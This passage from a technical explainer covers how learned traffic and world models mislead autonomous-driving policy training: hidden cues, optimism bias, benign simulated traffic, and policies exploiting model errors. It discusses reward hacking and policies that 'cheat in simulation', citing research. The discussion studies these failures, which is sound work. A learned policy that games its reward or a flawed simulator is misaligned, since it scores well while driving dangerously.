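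The figure of 90 per cent is a *conditional prediction*. It describes what other drivers do in the recorded situations where the ego car happened to merge. The figure of 50 per cent is an *interventional prediction*, which describes what they do if the ego car merges regardless of the circumstances that would have led a human to do so. Policy training needs the interventional one. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, $do(a)$ marks an action imposed from outside. With $y$ for yielding, $a$ for the merge and $u$ for the cue, the two predictions are

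$$P(y \mid a) = \sum_u P(y \mid a,u)\,P(u \mid a), \qquad P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_u P(y \mid a,u)\,P(u).$$

The formulas differ only in their weights. The conditional prediction uses 0.9, the share of yielding drivers among those whom humans merged in front of. The interventional prediction uses 0.5, the share of yielding drivers among all drivers.

This is enough to change which action the policy learns. Suppose merging in front of a yielding driver earns a reward of 1, merging in front of anyone else earns −1, and waiting for the next gap earns 0.3. In the model, merging has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so training favours it. On the road, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so waiting would be better. More recordings of the same kind would only make the 90 per cent estimate more precise. Making the policy merge as often as humans do doesn't help either, because a policy that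 merges half the time without seeing the cue still meets a yielding driver in only half of its merges.

### Drivers who get the plan in advance

The same error can arise without any hidden cue. Some prediction models take the ego car's planned path for the next several seconds as input. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) calls this task *conditional behaviour prediction*, and it is meant to answer questions of the form "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" In the recordings, however, the ego car's later movement depended on what the other driver did first. A car that accelerated through a junction usually did so because the other car had already begun to slow. When a planner gives the model a plan to accelerate in the same way, the model predicts the slowing that normally came before the acceleration.

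*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) demonstrates the effect with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car travels at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the robot car would normally give way. Instead, it accelerates hard to 10 metres per second. In simulations where the robot car reacted normally and happened to accelerate this way, the human-driven car always yielded and the cars never collided. When the researchers forced the robot car to accelerate this way, the human-driven car sometimes failed to yield, and when it did yield, it braked much later.

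Tang and colleagues looked for the same fault in a real prediction model. A driver cannot react to something that has not happened yet, so the ego car's path between two and six seconds from now should not improve a prediction of the other cars' first two seconds. It did improve the predictions of Trajectron++, a widely used model that predicts positions. On city recordings from the nuScenes dataset, the first two seconds of the ego car's path reduced the error in the other cars' final position by an average of 3.3 centimetres, and the two later segments, covering seconds two to six, reduced it by another 1.2 and 1.1 centimetres. These averages are small, but most recorded scenes involve little interaction, and the contribution varied widely from scene to scene.

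Models with this fault score better on standard accuracy tests. Giving Trajectron++ the ego car's path improved one accuracy measure by 13.4 per cent, but the improvement fell to 4.8 per cent when the researchers stopped later parts of the path from affecting earlier predictions. The recorded ego cars were also reacting to the traffic, so recorded outcomes follow the conditional distribution. Tang and colleagues conclude that a conditional model will always score higher than an interventional one if accuracy on recordings is the only test.

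A traffic model that predicts one short step at a time, as in the training loop for the merge, receives little or no information about the ego car's future movement. A hidden cue can still cause prediction errors. Once the ego car has begun to merge, the model's input includes that movement, which in the recordings was good evidence that the rear driver was willing to yield.

### Optimism bias

Some methods select for favourable traffic even more directly. The Decision Transformer is a network trained on recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards. Given a desired return, it outputs the action most likely to lead to that return. In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) explain the problem with two actions. The first gives a reward of 10 or −10, and the second gives 6 or 4, each with equal probability. If the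 user asks for a return of 10, the network picks the first action, even though its average reward is 0 and the second action's is 5. Optimism bias is this tendency to treat good luck as the result of the ego car's own action. In the merge example, a network asked for a clean merge would base its action only on recorded encounters in which the other driver yielded.

The test used a simple simulation of positions and speeds. The ego car follows another car, which brakes hard at the last moment in half of the trials and speeds away in the other half, with no warning of which it will do. A Decision Transformer conditioned on the highest return in the data crashed every time the leading car braked. With a lower target return it never crashed, but its return of 68.9 was well below the 78.6 of the best hand-written controller in the data.

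Their own method trains two networks, each with its own latent variable. One variable stands for what the ego car might do and the other for how the traffic might behave. With $\hat{R}_{ij}$ as the predicted return when ego behaviour $i$ meets traffic behaviour $j$, the method selects

$$\max_i \min_j \hat{R}_{ij},$$

the behaviour with the best worst case. It never crashed and reached a return of 78.5.

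The advantage was less clear in CARLA. On routes in a town absent from training, Villaflor and colleagues report that their method succeeded in 96.3 per cent of runs, compared with 92.0 per cent for the Decision Transformer with the highest target. Implicit Q-learning, which uses no traffic model, reached 99.0 per cent. Planning for the worst case can also make a car too cautious. In the example, merging would be worth 0.8 if 90 per cent of real drivers yielded, but a planner that considers only the worst case would still wait.

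Ordinary reinforcement learning in a traffic model avoids this bias because it draws the traffic's behaviour at random and averages the rewards. But the average reward is still wrong if the model's drivers yield 90 per cent of the time when real drivers would yield 50 per cent of the time.

### Traffic that ignores the ego car, and traffic that always gives way

If simulated drivers never respond to the policy's car, the policy cannot learn to influence them. In log replay, no one makes room when the car edges across from the slip road, though a real driver might. The policy may therefore learn to wait for a gap so large that no one has to make room, which on a busy motorway could mean stopping at the end of the slip road. It may also learn to speed away from cars behind it, when a human would trust them to brake.

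Log replay handles the hidden cue correctly. It plays back all 1,000 rear drivers whatever the ego car does, so a policy that always merges meets 500 that slow down. But this works only because the example assumes the rear drivers don't respond to the merge.

Developers sometimes use unresponsive traffic because it is faster to simulate. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, train a planner partly on imagined drives that take little compute. These come from a simplified world model, which assumes that the other vehicles "are not intelligent". The planner also trains in a fuller simulator.

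If simulated drivers always give way, the policy becomes overconfident instead. Every merge succeeds, so training doesn't reward the policy for checking whether the gap is large enough or the rear driver is slowing. Overconfidence is more dangerous than overcaution because it forces other drivers to brake, rather than just holding up traffic.

The clearest evidence that simulated traffic is too benign comes from world models that generate camera images. Driving datasets contain almost no collisions, because the people who record them usually avoid trouble in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests the effect of this gap using dashcam videos of 100 real accidents. The researchers gave each world model the image from half a second before the impact and the path that the ego car really took. Of two established models, Vista generated a collision in only 9 per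 cent of the scenes and GEM in only 12 per cent.

Only some of the missing collisions involved other road users giving way. In the most common failure, the generated ego car left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by stopping. In other scenes, the two vehicles stayed the same distance apart or the picture froze. These three failures accounted for nearly two-thirds of all scenes. In the remaining failures, another road user changed course or speed, or vanished. An ego car that leaves its path is perhaps the worst case for training, because the policy receives credit for an action it didn't take.

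The error also affected decisions in a small test with a real van and a pedestrian dummy on a cart. At each decision point, the researchers used a world model to choose between driving on and braking. After the dummy had begun to cross, Vista's predictions led to braking at only 30 per cent of these points.

### Changing what the ego car does

Researchers can test reactions directly by giving the ego car a path that differs from the recording and observing how the simulated traffic responds. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this in 2,636 recorded scenes from the nuPlan dataset. A planning model proposed alternative paths for the ego car, such as a turn in another direction, a lane change or an earlier stop. The researchers kept paths that were physically possible and put pressure on the surrounding traffic, and checked them by hand. Under log replay, 83 per cent of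 the scenes ended in a collision with the ego car.

They then ran six learned models that predict positions, both with the ego car on its altered path and in the usual way, with the model driving every car. The table gives the average number of simulated vehicles per scene that collided with the ego car through their own fault:

| Traffic model | Model drives every car | Ego car follows an altered path |
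|---|---|---|
| CTG (diffusion) | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD (diffusion) | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| MTR (direct path prediction) | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| SMART (tokens) | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK (tokens, with closed-loop training) | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok (tokens) | 0.010 | 0.141 |

All six models did better than log replay, which scored 0.983, so they react to the ego car. But the best token model has 14 times as many collisions as when it controls every car. Part of that increase arises because the researchers chose the altered paths to cause conflicts, and part because a model that drives every car can coordinate them.

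CATK is SMART with additional closed-loop training to limit compounding error. This training reduced collisions when the model drove every car but made no difference when the ego car took an altered path. Handling an unfamiliar driver is a different problem from correcting the model's own mistakes. More frequent replanning generally helped, since the simulated cars could respond sooner to the ego car. In its own test with outside planners, *AutoWorld* had about a third as many collisions with the ego car as its rival, so models evidently differ a lot in this respect.

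Simulated traffic can have few collisions without reacting as real drivers would. Zhang and colleagues measure safety, compliance with traffic rules and physical feasibility, and traffic that gently gave way to every intrusion would score very well. The results for *ReactDrive*, a world model that generates video, are ambiguous in the same way. Human raters preferred how its traffic reacted when the ego car's path was altered, and fewer of its frames contained a potential collision. But raters can only judge whether a reaction looks plausible, not how often real drivers would have reacted that way.

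*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) presents a causality benchmark on Waymo data that tests the policy for a related problem. The researchers kept the first second of each recorded scene and gave the ego car new destinations, for example by replacing a drive straight ahead with a left turn. An imitation planner that reached its original destination in 51 per cent of the scenes reached the new ones in 21 per cent, or 31 per cent when the researchers picked the predicted path closest to the destination. The planner had largely learned to continue its own past movement. It also confused correlation with cause, but this result concerns the ego car's behaviour and provides little evidence about how other drivers react.

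In one of the benchmark's preliminary checks, the ego car repeated its recorded drive. It collided in 0.1 per cent of the scenes when the other vehicles were also replayed, and in 17.6 per cent when they followed a rule, the Intelligent Driver Model. Vehicles that behaved exactly as the recorded drivers did would have caused almost no collisions. But the ego car couldn't adjust to small differences in how the others moved, so the rule did not cause all of the collisions. *nuPlan-R* (2025), which uses learned vehicles instead, also found that the rule-based ones react late in complex traffic and collide with the ego car more often.

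### What the remedies can fix

The simplest remedy is to hide the ego car's future from the traffic model. When Tang and colleagues did this in Trajectron++, the car's later path contributed almost nothing to earlier predictions. A model can also predict all the cars step by step while the programmer overwrites the ego car's movements. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) demonstrates a similar approach. However, comma.ai deliberately conditions its world model on future frames.

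*Prediction by Anticipation* (Banijamali, Rohani and colleagues, 2020) treats drivers as moving partly in response to where they expect others to go. Drivers form these expectations from what they can see now, such as an indicator or a car drifting towards the lane marking, so hiding the future from the traffic model does not rule out anticipation. But if the model's input contains only positions, it lacks the indicator, and the simulated driver may react later than a real one would.

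Separate latent variables for the policy and the traffic can help with hidden cues as well as with optimism bias. If the traffic variable represented whether the rear driver is yielding, and the simulator drew it independently of the ego car's action, the model would produce the correct 50 per cent. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the variable will represent this. It may instead encode the effects of the ego car's own actions, which Henaff and colleagues try to prevent with a technique called z-dropout.

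Another approach is to change the training data. The survivorship study trained a world model on a roughly equal mix of accident videos and ordinary driving, with extra weight on the parts of the image that contain other road users. Half a second before impact, this model generated the collision in 86 per cent of the accident scenes. It also generated collisions in 8 per cent of comparable scenes that ended safely, compared with 2 per cent for Vista and GEM. In the test with the pedestrian dummy, using this model led to braking at every decision point after the crossing began, but also to some unnecessary braking just before. Accident videos add outcomes that were missing from the data, but they still show only what happened after actions that human drivers chose.

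Developers can also disturb the ego car's path in simulation and train on the result. *SimScale* (2025) compares such data with and without reactive traffic. Reactive traffic raised one policy's driving score from 43.7 to 44.4 and another's from 45.6 to 46.7, even though the reactive set contained fewer scenes. These gains are small, and the policies learned by imitating a simulated expert rather than by optimizing a score. The traffic's reactions are also simulated, so they add no new observations of human drivers.

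### Why recordings may not settle the question

The merge example assumed that the rear driver had made up her mind before the ego car moved. Now suppose instead that there is no cue. Humans merge at random in half of all encounters. The rear driver slows down in 90 per cent of cases when the ego car merges and in 10 per cent when it waits. The two accounts produce identical recordings:

| | Rear driver slows | Rear driver does not slow |
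|---|---|---|
| Ego car merges | 450 | 50 |
| Ego car waits | 50 | 450 |

But a policy that always merges would meet a yielding driver half the time under the first account and 90 per cent of the time under the second. No training method can determine from this table which account is correct, however many encounters it contains, because the accounts differ in why the humans merged, and the table doesn't record that.

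Better recordings can resolve this ambiguity. If the data included the headlight flash, the model could separate the 50 merges in front of unwilling drivers from the other 450 and learn that none of those 50 drivers slowed down. Camera images may capture such cues where lists of positions do not. But if humans never merged in front of unwilling drivers, the recordings would contain no example of how such drivers react.

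The direct solution is a road experiment in which a supervised car could decide at random, within safe limits, whether to take a gap, so that its choice no longer depended on the rear driver's intentions. A few dozen such merges would be enough to tell 50 per cent from 90. Measuring how drivers respond across all the gaps, speeds and roads that a policy might try would take far more merges, and the merges that matter most for safety are too dangerous to make at random.

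## Why does a policy exploit the model's errors?

Recordings don't show how drivers would react to everything a policy might do, so every learned traffic model contains errors. These errors would do little harm if they changed every policy's score equally. But training searches for the policy with the highest score, and a policy can score highly either by driving well or by driving in a way that the model overrates.

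### Picking the best-looking plan

Suppose a model estimates the value of 100 plans for a merge, each worth exactly 0.5 on the road. Its errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 100 errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the plan that looks best appears to be worth about 0.75, although it is no better than the others. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans, from 1.5 standard deviations for ten plans to 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million. It shrinks if similar plans share the same errors. If the model overrated every plan by the same amount, the choice of plan would not change.

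Real plans differ in value, so the plan that looks best is usually better than average, though by less than the model predicts. If the true values and the model's errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-looking of 100 plans appears 0.35 better than average but is really 0.18 better. With errors three times as large, it appears 0.79 better but is really only 0.08 better.

Selection becomes dangerous when the model makes its largest errors on the worst plans. This is likely in driving, because recordings contain few reckless manoeuvres. Suppose that 90 of 100 plans are sensible, with a true value of 0.5, and ten are reckless, with a true value of −0.5. The model's errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for sensible plans and 0.8 for reckless ones. The average absolute error over all 100 plans is only about 0.1, yet the plan with the highest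 predicted value is reckless more than half the time. A test on recorded driving, which is almost all sensible, would put the average error at about 0.04. A model's average accuracy therefore gives no useful bound on its error for the selected plan.

Policy training repeats this selection after every batch of rollouts. If an action scores well only because the model happened to sample a cooperative driver, that luck tends to average out over later batches, but an error in a frozen traffic model persists. If the simulated rear driver brakes too readily whenever the ego car cuts in, cutting in scores well in every batch, and each update makes it more common. Errors that make a good plan look bad are harder to notice, because the policy stops trying that plan.

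### A demonstration on Interstate 80

Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, gave an early demonstration with real traffic data. They used 45 minutes of recordings from cameras on a 30-storey building overlooking Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area. The road has six lanes and a slip road there, and the traffic ranged from free-flowing to congested. They trained on 80 per cent of the 5,596 recorded vehicle trajectories and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

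The traffic model predicts a schematic view from above, not camera images. The state consists of the ego car's position and velocity and a small picture that shows the ego car and its neighbours as rectangles. The action is an acceleration and a change in steering angle. A neural network predicts the next state from the last 20 states, the action and a random latent vector $z$, which represents whatever the other inputs leave undetermined.

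The policy is trained to minimise a cost $C$ rather than maximise a reward. One part of the cost rises when another car enters a zone around the ego car, and this zone gets longer at higher speeds. The other part, with a weight of 0.2, measures how far the ego car overlaps the lane markings. The cost and the traffic model are both differentiable, so the researchers didn't need REINFORCE. They started from a recorded scene, ran the frozen model for several steps and calculated how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would change the predicted cost. This gradient guides the policy much more precisely than a single score per rollout, but wherever the model is wrong, it can point towards actions that lower the predicted cost because of the error.

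Henaff and colleagues expected this to cause problems because a network's predictions are more or less arbitrary outside the situations in its training data, and some of them will have a low cost. A system that kept collecting real driving data would correct these errors, because the policy would steer into the situations the model overrated and the model could learn what really happens there. With a fixed set of recordings, the model never gets that data, so the errors remain.

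Their remedy was to add an uncertainty cost $U$ to every predicted step:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[\,C(\hat{s}_{t+i}) + \lambda\, U(\hat{s}_{t+i})\,\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

They estimated $U$ with dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. Each selection gives a slightly different version of the traffic model. In a familiar scene the versions make nearly the same prediction, because the training data left them little freedom. In an unfamiliar scene they disagree. With $f_k$ for the version under selection $k$, and $d$ numbers in each predicted state, the uncertainty is the sum of the variances across versions:

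$$U(\hat{s}_{t+1}) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}_k\big[f_k(s_{1:t}, a_t, z_t)_j\big].$$

All versions receive the same $z$, so the formula mainly captures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and not the randomness of the traffic. The distinction matters on a busy motorway, where nobody can predict every lane change and a penalty on all unpredictability would discourage ordinary driving. One further adjustment was necessary because predictions become less certain along any rollout. For each step $t$ of the rollout, the researchers calculated the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the uncertainty on the training data, and charged the policy only for the excess:

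$$U \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \frac{U-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\Big).$$

A policy that stays within the usual range of uncertainty thus pays nothing.

Henaff and colleagues compared the policies' predicted costs with how they drove in a test environment:

| | Predicted cost | Uncertainty cost | Average distance driven (m) | Reached the end safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.05 | 1081.2 | 14.9 | 0.0 |
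| With the penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 | 73.5 |

The policy without the penalty had the lower predicted cost in the traffic model, but it never reached the end of the road in the test. The low predicted cost rules out the simplest explanation, that the training algorithm failed to find a good solution. The algorithm was searching for a policy that did well in the model, and it found one that did very well there.

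### What the baselines add

The full comparison uses each method's best rollout length and three training runs per method. The deterministic model makes one prediction for each situation, while the stochastic model draws a random $z$.

| Policy | Average distance driven (m) | Reached the end safely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | 209.4 | 100.0 |
| Constant speed and direction | 87.3 | 16.2 |
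| Imitation of single actions | 73.8 | 7.3 |
| Cost only, deterministic model | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Cost only, stochastic model | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| Imitation of whole recorded drives, deterministic model | 157.4 | 63.7 |
| Imitation of whole recorded drives, stochastic model | 70.0 | 4.6 |
| Cost and penalty, deterministic model | 162.4 | 69.1 |
| Cost and penalty, stochastic model | 166.8 | 71.8 |
| Cost and penalty, stochastic model with z-dropout | 171.2 | 74.8 |

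A car that did nothing drove five to seven times as far as the policies that minimised only predicted cost. Noise in the model alone can't easily explain why optimisation made the driving worse than doing nothing. The policy also failed completely with the stochastic model, so randomness in the simulated traffic offered little protection.

The penalty may work partly by keeping the policy close to human driving. A policy trained to reproduce whole recorded drives in the deterministic model, with no driving cost, succeeded in 63.7 per cent of the tests. A policy trained with both the driving cost and the uncertainty penalty succeeded in only slightly more, 69.1 per cent. Most of the improvement from zero could therefore come from staying in familiar situations rather than from finding better ways to drive.

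The test used log replay, in which the other cars follow their recorded paths and don't react to the car being tested. Henaff and colleagues explain that a more realistic test would need simulated drivers who respond as humans do, which is close to what they were trying to build. Some of the collisions would probably not have happened on a real road. But the car that held its speed and direction succeeded 16.2 per cent of the time in the same traffic, so replay alone can't explain a success rate of zero. The human drivers' perfect score means little, because their recordings contain no collisions.

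The last row of the table concerns a different weakness, the model's response to the ego car's actions. As in TrafficSim, a second network proposes $z$ during training. Here it does so from the true next state, which already contains the effects of the ego car's action. The model can therefore learn those effects from $z$ and make little use of the action itself, which would make it useless for comparing actions. With *z-dropout*, training sometimes replaces the proposed $z$ with a random draw that carries no information about the next state. The model can then reduce its error only by using the action and the past states.

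The gain in the main comparison, from 71.8 to 74.8 per cent, is about as large as the variation between training runs. The problem is clearer in an additional experiment, where training the policy with values of $z$ inferred from recorded futures instead of random ones reduced success from 63.6 to 19.2 per cent without z-dropout and from 72.1 to 30.8 per cent with it. Z-dropout helps, but it doesn't make the model fully responsive. The same fault may explain why imitation of whole drives failed with the stochastic model, since that method also used inferred values.

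### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

The Interstate 80 result is an extreme case, and it leaves open how often an imperfect model can mislead training. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, published in May 2026 by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, approaches this question mathematically. It defines exploitation as a disagreement about the order of two policies. With $J$ for the return in the real environment and $\hat{J}$ for the return in the model, a model is exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

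$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{J}(\pi') > \hat{J}(\pi).$$

The merge with the hidden headlight signal satisfies this definition. Merging every time was worth 0.8 in the model and 0 on the road, while waiting was worth 0.3 in both. A model that overrated both choices by 0.2 would be inaccurate but not exploitable, because waiting would still score higher. The two policies on Interstate 80 come close to satisfying the definition, but a strict test would compare the same quantity in both environments, and Henaff and colleagues reported predicted cost for the model and success rates for the test.

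The central theorem is that a reversed pair exists in any set of policies that contains an open subset (at least one policy together with all sufficiently similar ones), unless the return is *trivial* or the models are *equivalent*. A trivial return is the same for every policy, so there is nothing to rank. Equivalent models rank every pair of policies in the same order.

The proof treats a policy as a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. Each return has a gradient, the direction of change in these probabilities that raises it fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. The open subset can lack reversed pairs only if the gradients point in the same direction at every policy in it. Each return is a ratio of two polynomials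 in the policy's probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. Two models whose gradients point in the same direction throughout an open subset must therefore rank all policies alike, which makes them equivalent.

Even a small error in the model can make a worse policy score higher than a better one. Let $x$ be the probability that the policy merges into short gaps and $y$ the probability that it merges into long ones. Near the current policy, the real return rises by 1 for each unit increase in $x$ or $y$. The model is accurate for long gaps but overestimates the return from short ones by 10 per cent, so the return in the model rises by 1.1 for each unit of $x$. If $x$ rises by 0.1 and $y$ falls by 0.105, the real return changes by 0.1 − 0.105 = −0.005, but the return in the model changes by 0.11 − 0.105 = +0.005.

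Restricting the search to sensible policies does not remove the problem. The theorem also covers the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, however small, and the set of policies that choose the same action almost every time. So a developer can't rely on a good starting policy to exclude reversed pairs.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but the pair may be unimportant. In the example with the two gaps, the reversal is 0.005. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes artificial examples where the highest possible return is 10 and the two returns disagree by 0.3 in one case and 2 in another. To separate harmless reversals from serious ones, the paper also defines a version of exploitation that counts only reversals above a chosen size. The horizon it derives from the simulation lemma rules out only these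 larger reversals.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the pair. In the two-gap example, an algorithm that follows the model's gradient raises $x$ and $y$ together in a ratio of 1.1 to 1, which improves the real return almost as fast as possible. More generally, a small step along the model's gradient improves the real return as long as the angle between the model's gradient and the real one is less than 90 degrees.

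In one of the paper's artificial examples, the outcome of training depends on where it starts. The policy has one parameter, θ, which is the probability of choosing the first of two actions. The real return always rises with θ, but the return in the model falls until θ reaches about 0.3 and then rises. Training that follows the model's gradient therefore improves the policy if it starts at θ = 0.5 and worsens it if it starts at 0.2, although the model is exploitable in both cases.

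There is still reason to expect the danger to grow as training continues. The model's gradient is the sum of a real part and an error:

$$\nabla \hat{J} = \nabla J + \nabla(\hat{J} - J).$$

Early in training the policy drives badly and can improve in many real ways, such as not hitting the car ahead, so the first term is likely to dominate. As the policy approaches the best real driving it can achieve, this term shrinks towards zero, and any further gain in its model score comes from the second term. A policy may therefore get better on the road for some time and then get worse while its score in the model continues to rise.

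The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, but speeds and distances are continuous. The paper leaves the continuous case to future work. The theorem may not cover neural networks either. A network has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are traffic situations, so changing its behaviour in one situation usually changes its behaviour in others. The policies it can represent therefore need not include an open subset in the theorem's sense. A network can still exploit the model's errors, because the first half of the proof also works with the network's own parameters. Wherever the two gradients point in different directions, some small adjustment to the network will raise the score in the model and lower the real return.

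Choosing among a few finished policies is a different case, because a finite set of policies contains no open subset. The paper gives an example of three policies that rank in the same order under every possible transition model. The first earns the reward in both of the environment's states, the second in only one and the third in neither, so their ranking doesn't depend on how the environment moves between states. The researchers don't know of a general condition that developers could use to tell when a finite set is safe.

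### Bad rewards and unfamiliar scenes

Optimisation can produce bad driving even when the traffic model is perfect. In *reward hacking*, the policy earns a high reward that doesn't reflect what the designer wanted. Skalse and colleagues defined this in 2022 as two reward functions ranking a pair of policies in opposite orders. The definition of model exploitation adapts theirs by replacing the reward functions with transition models. For every case of model exploitation, some false reward would cause the same reversal in the real environment. It can be constructed by rewarding the states and actions that the worse policy visits more often.

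The reverse does not hold. Suppose one reward gives a point for every step of acceleration and another gives a point for every step of braking. The two rewards rank a policy that always accelerates and one that always brakes in opposite orders. But under either reward, each policy's total stays the same whatever the other cars do, so no error in a traffic model could change which policy scores higher.

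The distinction matters because better traffic predictions can't fix a bad reward. *CaRL* (2025) discusses an earlier method whose reward only penalised collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the ego car, the best policy under this reward is to stand still. The policy still learned to drive, partly because it also imitated human drivers and partly because it trained in log replay, where other cars run into a stationary ego car. More realistic traffic would have exposed the fault in the reward.

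Henaff and colleagues met a similar problem. Their proximity cost uses a zone around the ego car that gets shorter at lower speeds, so the policy could reduce its cost by slowing down. It sometimes slowed excessively and sped up again only when another car came close. They prevented this by blocking the part of the gradient that rewarded slowing. A policy trained in a perfect traffic model would have had the same incentive, because the cost itself made slow driving look safe.

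Policies also fail simply because they meet situations they have not learned to handle. A policy trained only on motorways may drive badly at a roundabout, even though no traffic model ever overrated its behaviour there. The imitation planner that often missed its new destinations in the test by Zhou and colleagues is an example, since it was not trained to optimise a score in a model.

Developers can tell these failures apart by scoring the policy on the same scenes, with the same reward, in the model and in the real environment. If the policy drives badly but scores well in both, the reward is at fault. If it scores badly in both, it hasn't learned to handle those scenes. If it scores well in the model but badly in reality, that points to an error in the model. To establish exploitation in the strict sense, developers also need a second policy that scores lower than the first in the model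 but higher in reality. Doing this test properly requires real drivers who respond to the policy, so most studies replace the real environment with another simulator.

### Evidence from recent driving simulators

Since 2025, several groups have described how learned simulators reward dangerous driving. In *AD-R1*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied world models that predict occupancy, a three-dimensional grid showing which parts of the space around the car are occupied. They found what they call an optimistic bias. When the ego car's planned path leads into a pedestrian, the model may predict that the pedestrian vanishes, and when the path leads onto a lawn, it may predict that the grass turns into asphalt. Reinforcement learning calculates the reward from the predicted scene, so these plans receive high scores.

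This bias makes the selection problem worse. In the calculation with 100 plans, the model was as likely to underrate a plan as to overrate it. A model trained on almost no crashes is far more likely to overrate a dangerous plan, and optimisation favours overrated plans. Yan and colleagues trained a model on artificial collisions and off-road drives as well as recorded driving. They report that refining two existing planners with this model raised their scores on the NAVSIM benchmark by 1.7 percentage points. That gain doesn't show how much damage a biased model would have done.

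The problem also affects simulators that predict only positions. *Beyond Simulation* (2025), which proposes tests for traffic simulators used in policy training, describes a failure that gives a policy an incentive not to stop at intersections. The policy's goal is to avoid collisions, which is a reasonable reward, so the fault lies in the simulated traffic. The company comma.ai, which describes training in a camera-image world model in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), has also reported that policies cheat in simulation.

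*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested how well camera world models can be used to choose between two plans. The test used 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two driving policies had proposed different paths and only one path succeeded. A world model generated the future for each path, and a reward function picked the path whose generated future scored higher. With Vista as the world model, the chosen paths had an average driving score of 0.637. With the paper's own model, which was also trained on accident videos, the average was 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have given 0.959.

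The same study explains why Vista so often gave driving on the higher reward in the test with the pedestrian dummy. In the images Vista generated, the dummy stayed at a roughly constant distance from the van, even though the van was supposed to be approaching, so driving on kept a high reward. The experiments involved no policy training, only a choice between two plans, which is about the weakest selection possible. A policy trained on such images would receive the same false reward many thousands of times.

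Outside driving, *HaWMPO* (2026) describes the same risk for robots that learn from generated images. The most complete account of a policy failing in this way is *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), which rebuilt a learned simulator of the four-legged ANYmal D from 10,000 rows of recorded data, none of which contained a fall. The rebuilt simulators were accurate on recordings not used to train them. Walking policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 simulated episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes when physics instead of the learned model determined the outcome.

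The failed policies' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of a policy by the simulator's original developers. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* calls this model exploitation, and the gap between 0.2 and 100 per cent is hard to describe otherwise. However, some of the distance may come from the researchers' choice of commands rather than the policies' search for high scores, because only 12.8 per cent of the speed commands used in training were close to one of the 21 commands in the recordings.

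## How long should simulated rollouts be?

Prediction errors grow along a rollout, so stopping early can limit exploitation, but it can also end the rollout before good and bad choices receive different rewards. One second into the merge, the ego car has barely begun to move across, and the policy has received the same reward whether it chose a gap that is too short or one that is long enough. A rollout that ends there can't train the policy to prefer the longer gap.

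An unprotected turn, which crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow, raises the same problem. An oncoming car 60 metres away at 15 metres per second takes four seconds to arrive. A two-second rollout may end with the ego car in the oncoming car's path but before any collision, so the policy isn't penalised.

### Rollout length and effective horizon

Developers can set the rollout length, $k$, separately from the effective horizon, $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The rollout length limits how far the model predicts, while the effective horizon limits how far ahead rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first ten steps carry only about 10 per cent of the total weight on rewards, so a ten-step rollout on its own leaves out most of what the policy is supposed to maximise. An 80-step rollout covers only 55 per cent.

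Many methods fill this gap with a learned value estimate $V(s)$, a network's guess at the discounted reward still to come from state $s$. The return of a rollout then becomes

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_k).$$

Suppose a rollout stops as the ego car edges towards a gap, and 85 per cent of such situations end in a clean merge worth 1 and the rest in a crash worth −1. Ignoring the discount, the correct value estimate would be 0.7. If the gap usually closed, the estimate would be negative, and the policy would learn to avoid that gap even though the rollout stopped before the crash.

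The network learns these values from the rollouts. For a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, training moves $V(s)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, which is called bootstrapping. Rollouts that start late in a merge, with the rear car a metre away, often end in a crash, so the values of those states fall. Rollouts that stop in such states then have lower returns, which lowers the values of earlier states, so a crash at seven seconds can influence a decision at one second.

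However, the model's errors also affect the value estimate. If every step in this chain comes from the model, the values eventually match the return of one very long rollout in the model, at least in a problem small enough to list all its states. If the model makes a simulated driver accelerate too hard at every step, that error recurs throughout the chain. Short rollouts help because they keep the model's predictions close to situations that really occurred, where its one-step error is likely to be smaller.

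### Branched rollouts

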